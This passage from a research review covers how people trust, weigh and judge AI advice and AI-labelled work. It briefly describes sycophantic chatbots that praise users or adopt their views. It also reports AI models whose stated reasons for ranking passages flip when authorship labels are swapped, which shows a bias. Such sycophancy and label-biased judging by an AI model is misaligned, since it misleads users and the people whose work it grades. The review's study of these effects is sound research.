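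The models' own probabilities ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates did so only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

People also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions, but this is weaker evidence of misplaced trust. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only about half right. Even someone with a fair idea of how accurate the models usually are could have overestimated their accuracy on these questions.

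In the second experiment, another 179 people saw answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

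The effect of length comes close to a strict halo effect. An answer that seemed thorough also seemed more accurate, although the experimenters had set its length without regard to whether it was right. The effect of wording is different, because "I am sure" is itself a claim about accuracy, and believing it is as reasonable as believing a colleague who says the same. It could mislead people here because the experimenters had chosen the wording regardless of the model's own probabilities. When they analysed only the cases where the wording matched those probabilities, people's confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely.

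But people did not answer more questions correctly in those cases, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants could overrule the model but chose its answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. For people who know little about a subject and can't look anything up, following the AI may be the best policy available.

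A confident tone may also affect how people judge themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a confident AI remained more confident after it was gone. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

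In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 Americans eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

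The first two columns of the table show how often people's final answers were correct. The last column projects the overall result for an AI that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would react to its answers in the same way.

| What came with the answer | AI right | AI wrong | Projected for a 90% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 72.1% |
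| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer with nothing else, 65% of people wrote down a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it added an explanation. People thought the explanations justified right and wrong answers about equally well, rating them 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. These results are the most direct evidence here that a satisfying answer can replace further enquiry.

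When an AI's false explanation persuades people, that is not clear evidence of a halo effect, because false reasons can also persuade people who pay close attention to them. To isolate the effect of a good impression, an experiment would need explanations that sound equally good but contain nothing relevant to the question.

Sources were the only addition that reduced acceptance of wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly be because those who were already suspicious clicked more often. Most people who clicked still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

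Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. Some participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible just because it had links. So the manager might trust a cost estimate more because it has a footnote, even if she never reads it. If the links had been fake or irrelevant, they could have done more harm than good.

Whether adding explanations to sources helps people depends on how often the AI is right. Explanations raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong, so they would improve overall accuracy if an AI was right more than about 57% of the time. An assistant that is nearly always right could therefore help people more by adding explanations, even though they would make its remaining errors harder to catch.

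Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People could have caught these errors from the explanations alone, but they still agreed with 70% of those answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so those three questions may also have differed in other ways.

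Blanchard and colleagues mention a suggestion that regular users may rely on the AI to monitor their thinking for them, a state known as "cognitive surrender". Kim and colleagues' results look like an example, since people who saw an explanation were right 78% of the time when the AI was right and 17% when it was wrong. But the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer unaided, so most participants had little knowledge to check the AI's answer against. Questions that people usually get right alone but get wrong after bad advice would provide better evidence of surrender.

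### Warmth and agreement

In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, a teacher's warmth made his other traits seem better. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) found a more complicated reaction to compliments from an AI assistant. In the study, 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with one of four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot either praised the user or kept a neutral tone, and either adopted the user's view or kept presenting both sides. People then rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale.

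| Demeanour | Adopts the user's view | Presents both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot that combined praise with agreement seemed the least authentic, and one participant compared it to a "yes man". Without the praise, agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic. One man whose neutral chatbot agreed with him thought it did so because he was "making good points", not because it was programmed to. Compliments may therefore alert people to sycophancy. If so, removing them without changing the assistant's stance would make sycophancy harder to notice.

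The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The overall interaction was significant (p = 0.033), but the reported standard errors imply that neither row of the table shows a clear difference on its own (p is roughly 0.09 for the first and 0.19 for the second). The demeanours were also less distinct than intended, with participants rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81.

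Sun and Wang linked authenticity to trust statistically, so lower trust could have other causes. Praise also gave people a stronger sense of human contact, which was associated with higher trust, so the same compliment might raise trust in one way and lower it in another. The experiment also doesn't show whether people who trusted the chatbot checked its answers less, because opinions about self-driving cars can't be checked against a correct answer. Participants' opinions did not change significantly overall.

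### Does early success make people careless?

A run of good answers from an AI might give people a favourable impression that makes them check its later answers less carefully. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people, who each checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so they could control which were wrong. For some participants the first three figures were all right, and for the others they were all wrong. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

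The first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how many later errors people missed or how many correct figures they rejected. With so many participants, the experiment would probably have detected a large effect. People had the original table in front of them, so they may have judged each suggestion on its own. Some may also not have noticed whether the first three were right, and any mistakes they missed couldn't have lowered their opinion of the AI. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

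Beck and colleagues cite earlier research by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Early success may therefore increase reliance in some tasks, but it doesn't reliably make people careless.

People's existing opinion of AI predicted their performance better than this AI's first three answers did. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. A general liking for AI may have influenced how they judged particular figures, which would resemble a halo effect. However, the researchers did not assign these attitudes, so other differences between people could explain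 the result.

The experiment also shows how over-reliance can grow even when people's impression of the AI doesn't improve. In half the conditions, people had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This led them to reject fewer suggestions, including fewer wrong ones, presumably because accepting a figure was less work. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

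### Which source comes first

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans how they felt about four Amazon products and how likely they were to buy them for a friend. Participants answered after reading the seller's description, then after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then after seeing the other. The researchers prepared a positive and a negative version of each AI summary and paired them with positive or negative reviews.

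The summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, compared with 0.39 when it came afterwards. The published estimates imply that a negative summary shown first lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only 0.3. The seller's description may already have left people fairly positive, with less room for their ratings to rise. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and people moved more toward them when the summary and reviews disagreed.

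Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of order to anchoring, in which the first information people receive pulls their later judgments toward it. But sensible inference could produce much the same pattern, because a summary adds little for someone who has just read several reviews, while the reviews can still add details after a summary. If anchoring were the whole explanation, the reviews should also have had less influence when they came second.

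Comparing people's final ratings would be a better test of anchoring. If people see the same summary and reviews in different orders, the order shouldn't affect the final rating of someone who simply weighs the evidence, but an anchored person would finish closer to whichever source came first. The main analysis instead measures the shift after each source, so it can't clearly separate anchoring from weighing the evidence.

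Participants were not fully aware of what had influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28%. Helpfulness and influence are not quite the same, since a person can find a source unhelpful because she thinks it swayed her unfairly, but the mismatch fits Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people often don't know what has influenced them.

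### From one task to another

Even someone who checks an answer has to decide what it implies about the AI's other answers. With people, difficulty is a useful guide, since a colleague who can solve a hard calculus problem can almost certainly do long division. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) reports that people apply the same reasoning to AI. In its laboratory experiments, people treated success at something humans find hard, or failure at something humans find easy, as strong evidence about the AI's overall ability. This can lead them to give an AI tasks it does badly, or to abandon a useful one because of one silly mistake.

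An earlier abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), also describes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. When answers were equally uninformative, users' trust and engagement fell more after those that looked less like the answer a person would expect. So users also judged the AI by how human its mistakes seemed.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimates. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks in subjects such as mathematics, literature and law.

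For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so they evidently don't treat every good answer as proof of general ability. A computer program could partly predict the changes they did make from the wording of the questions, which suggests that different people make similar inferences.

Such inferences can make a more capable AI less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues calculate its reliability from the tasks that people choose to give it:

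reliability in use = sum over tasks of (share of use × accuracy on that task)

They give the example of one AI that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who understands the first AI's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it is right 100% of the time. After seeing the second AI do multivariable calculus, she assumes it can do all mathematics. If she divides her questions equally among arithmetic and the two kinds of calculus, the second AI is right only 67% of the time, even though it can do everything the first can and more.

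Vafa and colleagues then estimated how this would affect real language models. Larger models did better when mistakes were minor, but when mistakes were serious they could do worse than smaller ones, because people became overconfident in them after a short interaction. The estimate came from a simulation based on people's predictions, not from tasks they had handed over. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones it used, so the ranking is out of date, but overconfidence remains a problem wherever an AI's abilities are uneven in ways users don't expect.

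*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted performance on one task from performance on another. They predicted humans' performance well and language models' performance poorly, apparently because they applied a rule to the models that works for humans.

### Halo effect, anchoring or reasonable inference?

Inferring an AI's ability from its past answers is reasonable, and not a halo effect, when success on one task predicts success on the other. It is an error when the prediction fails, and a bias when people keep making the inference despite clear evidence against it. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. This finding is the closest match to Thorndike's officer ratings, and it is stronger evidence of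 a halo effect than those ratings were.

The three explanations make different predictions, so experiments can separate them.

| Explanation | Prediction | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Halo effect | An irrelevant good quality makes the answer seem more accurate | Vary the quality at random, tell people that it is random, and see whether it still affects them |
| Anchoring | Final judgments stay closer to whatever came first | Show the same information in both orders and compare final judgments |
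| Inference from a track record | Trust follows past results and changes when they stop being a good guide | Vary how well success on one task predicts success on another |

By this standard, even the effect of length in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment is only a probable halo effect. Participants did not know that the experimenters had varied the length of the explanations, so they could have inferred that a longer one probably drew on more relevant knowledge. If they still trusted long explanations more after learning that length was random, that inference could not explain why.

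An experiment based on the manager's table of costs could also test whether a good impression replaces checking. Participants would receive a polished or plain table with a right or wrong total, and half would learn that a coin toss had decided the format. The researchers would record who added up the column and who accepted the total. If fewer people added up the column in the polished table than in the plain one, even among those who knew about the coin toss, the table's appearance would have replaced checking.

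## Does advice carry more weight when people think an AI gave it?

An adviser's identity can sway people before they read the advice. Suppose the manager receives an estimate of 160 days for her database move and is told that it came from either a consultant or an AI. If she shifts her own estimate further toward 160 in one case than in the other, the label caused the difference, since the number is the same. Psychologists studied this question years before ChatGPT, using advice from simple statistical models, and two of their best-known findings seem to conflict.

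### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people play admissions officers. In the first of five experiments, 361 participants used application data to forecast how real business students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first saw how well the model did on 15 students, some saw how well they did themselves, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students.

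On average, people would have earned more by relying on the model ($1.78) than on themselves ($1.38). Yet those who had seen the model's results were far less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat their own forecasts. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger on average, did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and his co-authors call this reluctance "algorithm aversion".

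Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the reverse. They asked 202 people to guess how heavy a person in a photograph was, gave them advice and let them revise their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and only one pound too low. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated it from other people's estimates, and the rest read that it was the average of other people's estimates. The weight on advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. If the manager started from 100 days and gave the estimate of 160 the same weights, she would settle on 127 days if told it came from an algorithm and 118 if told it came from people.

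The label had a similar effect when participants predicted songs' chart positions (0.37 versus 0.21) and how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 versus 0.26). Logg and her co-authors described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, who on average predicted that people would give more weight to the human advice.

People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. The usual statistical benchmark is for people to move their estimate halfway toward one other person's guess, and all the way toward the average of several hundred. Participants moved 24% of the way toward the person's advice and 34% of the way toward the algorithm's, so they undervalued both, and the algorithm by more.

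### Why both findings can be true

Logg's participants never learned how accurate the algorithm was. Logg and colleagues point out that in the earlier experiments, participants who had not seen the model's results either preferred it to a human or had no clear preference. The aversion was therefore a reaction to seeing mistakes, not a general dislike of algorithms.

Some of that reaction may have been reasonable. People who saw only the model's results learned that it missed by more than 20 percentiles on average, and could have believed that they would do better. That doesn't justify the reaction of people who saw both sets of results, since 83% of them, across the five experiments, had seen the model do better.

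Mistakes don't always make people less willing to take advice. Early errors made no meaningful difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment on greenhouse gas figures, where people could check each suggestion against a table. People can't check a forecast until the outcome is known, so an adviser's record may matter most when they have nothing else to judge the advice by.

People can also become less willing to accept advice from an AI that makes no mistakes. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people AI advice on a series of personal finance decisions. The advice was always appropriate, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice as the series went on. The researchers attribute this to the effort of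 repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own judgment. A fall in acceptance over time therefore doesn't prove that people are penalizing the AI for errors.

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and her co-authors used a task from the earlier experiments, in which people estimate how US states rank by number of airline passengers. Before seeing any results, participants chose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the choice was between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. They were equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but trusted their own estimate more than a stranger's. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore overconfidence in oneself. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and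 colleagues found that people who had seen a model make mistakes were also averse to using it when the alternative was a stranger's estimate.

The type of task is a less certain explanation. Earlier studies that Logg and her co-authors review found that people preferred their friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes to a computer's, and that people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor more readily than a computer. But friends know a person's tastes and doctors are experts, so people had reason to expect better advice from them. People gave identical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a group of strangers, even on a question about romantic attraction. Their preference may depend on whether they think the human knows something the machine doesn't, rather than on how subjective the question is.

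### The belief that machines are objective

One proposed reason people trust algorithms is the belief that machines are objective, unaffected by moods or self-interest. When asked to define an algorithm, 42% of the 226 people in Logg's samples described a mathematical calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. In the photograph experiment, people who were more comfortable with numbers gave more weight to the algorithm's advice but not to the human advice. These results fit the explanation but don't test it, because people may also trust an algorithm for its accuracy or for the amount of data behind it.

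The belief is more dangerous when the assistant is sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues warn that users may mistake agreement with their own view for a neutral judgment. They tested whether labelling a reply as written by an AI changed its effect, in an experiment with 801 people that used the same four imagined conflicts as their study of warm and neutral replies. An AI wrote all the replies, which either endorsed or criticised what the participant had supposedly done. Half the participants believed that another person had written the reply, and the rest believed that an AI had. The table shows the estimated effects in points on seven-point scales.

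| Rating | Endorsement instead of criticism | Human label instead of AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +1.55 | Not significant |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.04 | Not significant |
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.68 | +0.56 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.68 | +1.09 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.96 | +0.67 |

People trusted the adviser less, especially its integrity, when they were told it was an AI, but its endorsement did not sway their view of the conflict significantly less. Being told that an AI wrote a flattering reply therefore gave them little protection. However, the published margins of error suggest that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, of up to about half a point, in how much endorsement changed people's sense of being in the right.

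Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw their adviser as more objective. After an endorsement, they felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends. Cheng and her co-authors take this as a sign that believing machines are objective makes sycophancy more harmful. But they measured perceived objectivity instead of assigning it, so people may have called an adviser objective because it had convinced them. And if the AI label had made advice seem objective enough to matter, endorsements should have had more effect under that label than under the human one, but the researchers detected no such difference.

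A study of health advice also gives the idea little support. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults advice on whether a woman should freeze her eggs. The advice was neutral, leaned conservative or leaned liberal, and supposedly came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants noticed the slant, and its effect on how biased the advice seemed did not differ significantly between the three sources. An AI label evidently doesn't make an obvious slant look neutral. It may still hide a slant that matches the reader's own view, but this comparison did not isolate that case.

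### Arguments about public policy

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues measured the opinions of 1,601 Americans before and after they read an AI-written political message. Each message was about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and the researchers had corrected its factual errors. Participants were told that an expert AI model or a human policy expert had written the message, or were told nothing about its author.

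On average, the messages shifted support for the policies by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, with a 95% range from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more. Results with the AI label and with no label differed by only 0.11 points. The AI label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, so they had not simply overlooked it.

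The result is a fairly strong argument against relying on AI labels to weaken propaganda, but it doesn't rule out some effect. Within the range, the AI label could remove nearly a third of the message's influence compared with a human expert label, but less than a fifth compared with no label. Gallegos and her co-authors consider the comparison with no label more relevant to labelling laws, because human writing would usually be unlabelled under them. When they excluded people who did not believe the label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Older participants also responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

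The researchers chose little-discussed policies on which people could easily change their minds, and described the AI as an expert. The result might differ if the label made the AI sound less impressive, or if readers already suspected manipulation on the subject.

Evidence from conversations is mixed. Gallegos and her co-authors cite work in which talking with an AI was persuasive whatever people believed they were talking to. But *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of health communication, describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a human. The review also reports that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this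 effect.

### What people say and what they do

People tend to react more negatively to an AI label when they rate the source of advice than when researchers measure how much the advice influences them. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found this with answers to four medical questions about topics such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. Participants read that the answers came from a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a doctor working with AI. Whatever the label, ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a doctor had edited them.

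In the first experiment, with 1,050 people, those who saw the doctor label rated the answers as more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) than those who saw the AI label did, but no easier to understand. So the AI label did not lower every rating, as a reverse halo effect would. When the label named both an AI and a doctor, ratings were as low as for the AI alone.

The second experiment, with 1,230 people in the UK, had similar results and added two measures. People were less willing to follow advice when they thought AI had been involved. But when they could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, 19.3% did so after seeing the doctor label, 18.5% after the AI label and 22.9% after the combined label. Neither of the other labels differed significantly from the doctor label, though with about 400 people per group, the experiment could have missed a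 gap of several percentage points. Someone could also save a link out of curiosity about a chatbot, without intending to take its advice.

Patients may also think less of a doctor who uses AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated fictional doctors. Their average willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 points when the description didn't mention AI, 3.32 when the doctor used it for administration and 3.16 when the doctor used it for diagnosis. They also rated the doctors who used AI as less competent and less trustworthy. Nobody was choosing a real doctor, so these answers again show only what people say they would do.

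A much larger body of evidence suggests that such statements overstate AI's disadvantage. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators had about the same influence on people's attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less influence on what people said they intended to do. The meta-analysis doesn't isolate the effect of the AI label, because the AI and human messages may also have differed in content. Still, the difference between intentions and behaviour is what one would expect from the medical experiments.

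Several things could produce this difference. When people rate their trust in advice, they may be expressing a view about who ought to give it, such as that a doctor should answer medical questions. That view doesn't make an AI's reasons any less convincing. People may also be poor judges of what influences them, as they were in Frantzi and colleagues' spoken conversations about feminism. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, includes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human, particularly a human expert. That experiment measured how persuasive the arguments seemed, and Gallegos and her co-authors found no corresponding difference in how much arguments persuaded people.

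### When money is at stake

The label can also lead people to follow bad advice. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, used an experiment with real payments to examine how far people rely on AI advice when they decide under risk. Participants followed the AI even when its advice contradicted both the information in front of them and their own assessment. This often led to inefficient outcomes for them and had undesirable effects on third parties. According to Koch, knowing that the advice came from an AI was enough to trigger the over-reliance.

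This is closer to Logg's results than to those on medical advice or quarrels. One possible reason for the difference is how much the advice contains besides its conclusion. A number such as "163 pounds" gives the reader almost nothing to evaluate except its source, so the label can have a large effect. An argument for a policy can persuade by its reasons, whoever wrote it. An experiment could test this by varying both the label and whether the advice includes reasons.

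People also act on AI advice about investments. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports that people dividing a pension balance among several assets responded substantially to a single recommendation from a general-purpose AI. They mainly changed how much risk they took, without a robust improvement in returns for a given level of risk. The paper compares this with a field experiment by Yang and colleagues (2026), in which savings bank customers received AI-based advice before a series of choices between two investment options. The pension result doesn't show whether people would have responded less to the same recommendation from a person.

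### Has the label's effect changed as AI has spread?

If familiarity made people more comfortable with AI advice, the disadvantage of an AI label should shrink over time. No experiment covered here repeats the same test over several years, so the evidence is indirect. Gallegos and her co-authors collected their data in 2024 and found that the label's effect did not depend on people's previous experience with AI. This is some reason to doubt that experience alone will change the effect much.

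In an experiment that Landrum and her co-authors ran in July 2025, participants still found health advice from a human nurse more credible than the same advice from an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. But whether the advice matched common sense mattered at least as much as its source. For example, participants found advice to seek emergency care for chest discomfort more credible than advice to treat it as acid reflux, although the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely. The researchers kept only participants who could correctly name the source, so the label may matter less to people who barely notice it.

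In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), an AI label on financial advice made no significant difference, compared with no label, to how clear, safe or knowledgeable the advice seemed. The participants were 285 American adults, three quarters of whom used AI regularly or frequently, and they judged advice on decisions such as paying off debt. A label naming a certified financial planner made the source seem more knowledgeable, by 0.23 standard deviations. Wording had broader effects than labels. When the facts and recommendation were the same, participants rated text in the style of a financial planner as clearer and more relevant than text in the style of an AI, by 0.33 standard deviations.

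These studies made different comparisons, so their results may not mean that the disadvantage is disappearing. Landrum and her co-authors compared AI with a human professional, while Kapadia and colleagues compared an AI label with no label. Two years earlier, Gallegos and her co-authors had also found practically no difference between an AI label and no label. So people may be giving extra credit to human experts rather than marking AI down, and that may not have changed.

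Opposite reactions can also cancel out in the average. In Landrum's experiment, participants more sceptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent than other participants did. If sceptics come to trust AI more while others grow warier, the average effect of the label could stay the same for years.

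## Do people rate the same work differently when told an AI made it?

Labels can also change how people judge a finished work, such as a short story, a painting or the project plan that the manager's colleagues marked down. To isolate this effect, experimenters give everyone the same work and randomly choose whether to tell each person that a human or an AI made it. The most informative designs add a group that isn't told who made the work, because without it researchers can't separate a bonus for human authorship from a penalty for AI authorship. Suppose readers rate a poem 5.2 out of 7 when they think a person wrote it, 5.0 when no author is named and 4.6 when they think an AI wrote it. The 0.6-point gap is then a 0.2-point bonus for people plus a 0.4-point penalty for AI.

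These experiments usually keep the true source constant, often by using only human work. They can therefore show how the label affects ratings but not whether AI work is better or worse, a limit that *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out.

### One bus ride in thirty styles

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book from 1947, tells the same trivial story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 ways. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these versions in English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and one in Cockney dialect. They had GPT-4 rewrite the book's plainest version in each of the same styles. The 556 participants each compared five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the style.

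Some participants saw no authors' names. Others saw true labels, and the rest saw swapped labels, so that GPT-4's passage appeared under Queneau's name and Queneau's appeared as the work of GPT-4. Thirteen AI models from several companies did the same task. Haverals and Martin calculate bias like this:

bias = share choosing the AI's passage with swapped labels − share choosing it with true labels

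The passages are the same in both conditions, so any difference in their quality cancels out.

| Share choosing the AI's passage | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Bias, in percentage points | 13.7 | 34.3 |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages. Correct labels removed that preference, and swapped labels strengthened it. People also decided faster with labels, taking about 90 seconds instead of 116, which suggests they used the labels to avoid some of the work of judging.

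The labels were not evenly matched. One read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some people may have been favouring a named author rather than human writing in general. Readers who knew the book could also reasonably expect Queneau's own passage to suit the style. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test with neutral labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and then with labels that favoured the AI, "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The bias was about as large both times. But they ran these repeats only on AI models, so we still don't know how much of the human participants' bias came from Queneau's name.

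### AI raters and their reasons

All 13 models were more biased than people were on average. In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the bias was 25.8 points. The bias therefore doesn't depend on quirks of GPT-4's prose. Haverals and Martin ran the first study's tests between April and June 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

One of the styles is the lipogram, which avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e", so anyone can check whether a version follows the rule. The translation of Queneau's version never uses "e", while GPT-4's version uses it nine times. AI models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials with true labels and in 23 of 36 when it carried the human label. People chose it in 12 of 31 trials with true labels and in 6 of 33 with swapped labels. That drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the human label made people overlook the broken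 rule.

The models also had to justify their choices, so each model's reasons could be compared when the labels on the same two passages were swapped. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words when they were labelled as his and dismissed them as excessive when they were labelled as AI-written. Across 5,846 of these comparisons, the models switched their choice 32.5% of the time. When a model cited rule-following both times, it changed which passage the argument favoured in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for clarity. On each criterion, at least 85% of the reversals favoured whichever passage had the human label. The models wrote these reasons after choosing, so the reasons don't reveal how the models decided.

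Haverals and Martin suggest that models pick up a bias against AI writing from their training text, and that training on human ratings teaches them to defer to human attitudes. If so, the bias would be related to sycophancy, but the experiments don't test where it comes from. The bias could also matter outside literature, because organisations use language models to grade essays and screen job applications, and these models, like human graders, might give lower marks to writers who admit using AI.

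### Does the penalty hold for short stories?

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that the stated author had no reliable effect on ratings. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two summer stories of about 200 words and gave each participant one of them. A line above the story named the author as either "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or Claude, and some participants saw no such line. Readers rated the story's creativity and originality, how much they enjoyed it and how likely they were to recommend it. They also guessed how long the author had spent on it.

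| Label | Average rating (out of 7) | Estimated writing time |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| None | 4.37 | 75 minutes |
| AI | 4.52 | 6 minutes |

None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. The estimates of writing time differed enormously, although an AI had written both stories in every condition. (The times are geometric means, which keep a few huge guesses from dominating the average.)

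The label's effect also depended on readers' attitudes to AI. Among people who saw the AI label, those one standard deviation more positive about AI were 1.17 points more willing to recommend the story, compared with 0.39 points among people who saw the human label. People who disliked AI were more willing to recommend the story when it had a human label, while enthusiasts were about equally willing either way. This difference between readers can shrink an average penalty but can't eliminate it, because that would require some readers to prefer the AI label.

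With 254 participants in three groups, the experiment could detect only medium-sized effects. The published averages imply a 95% range for the effect of the AI label, compared with the human one, from about 0.64 points lower to 0.24 points higher. A modest penalty is therefore possible, and *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports one across sixteen experiments in which people read poems and stories labelled as written by an AI or a person. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, these experiments involved 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, and disclosing AI lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. A story rated 4.72 would lose about 0.3 points, which is well within the range from Todasco and Cesare's data.

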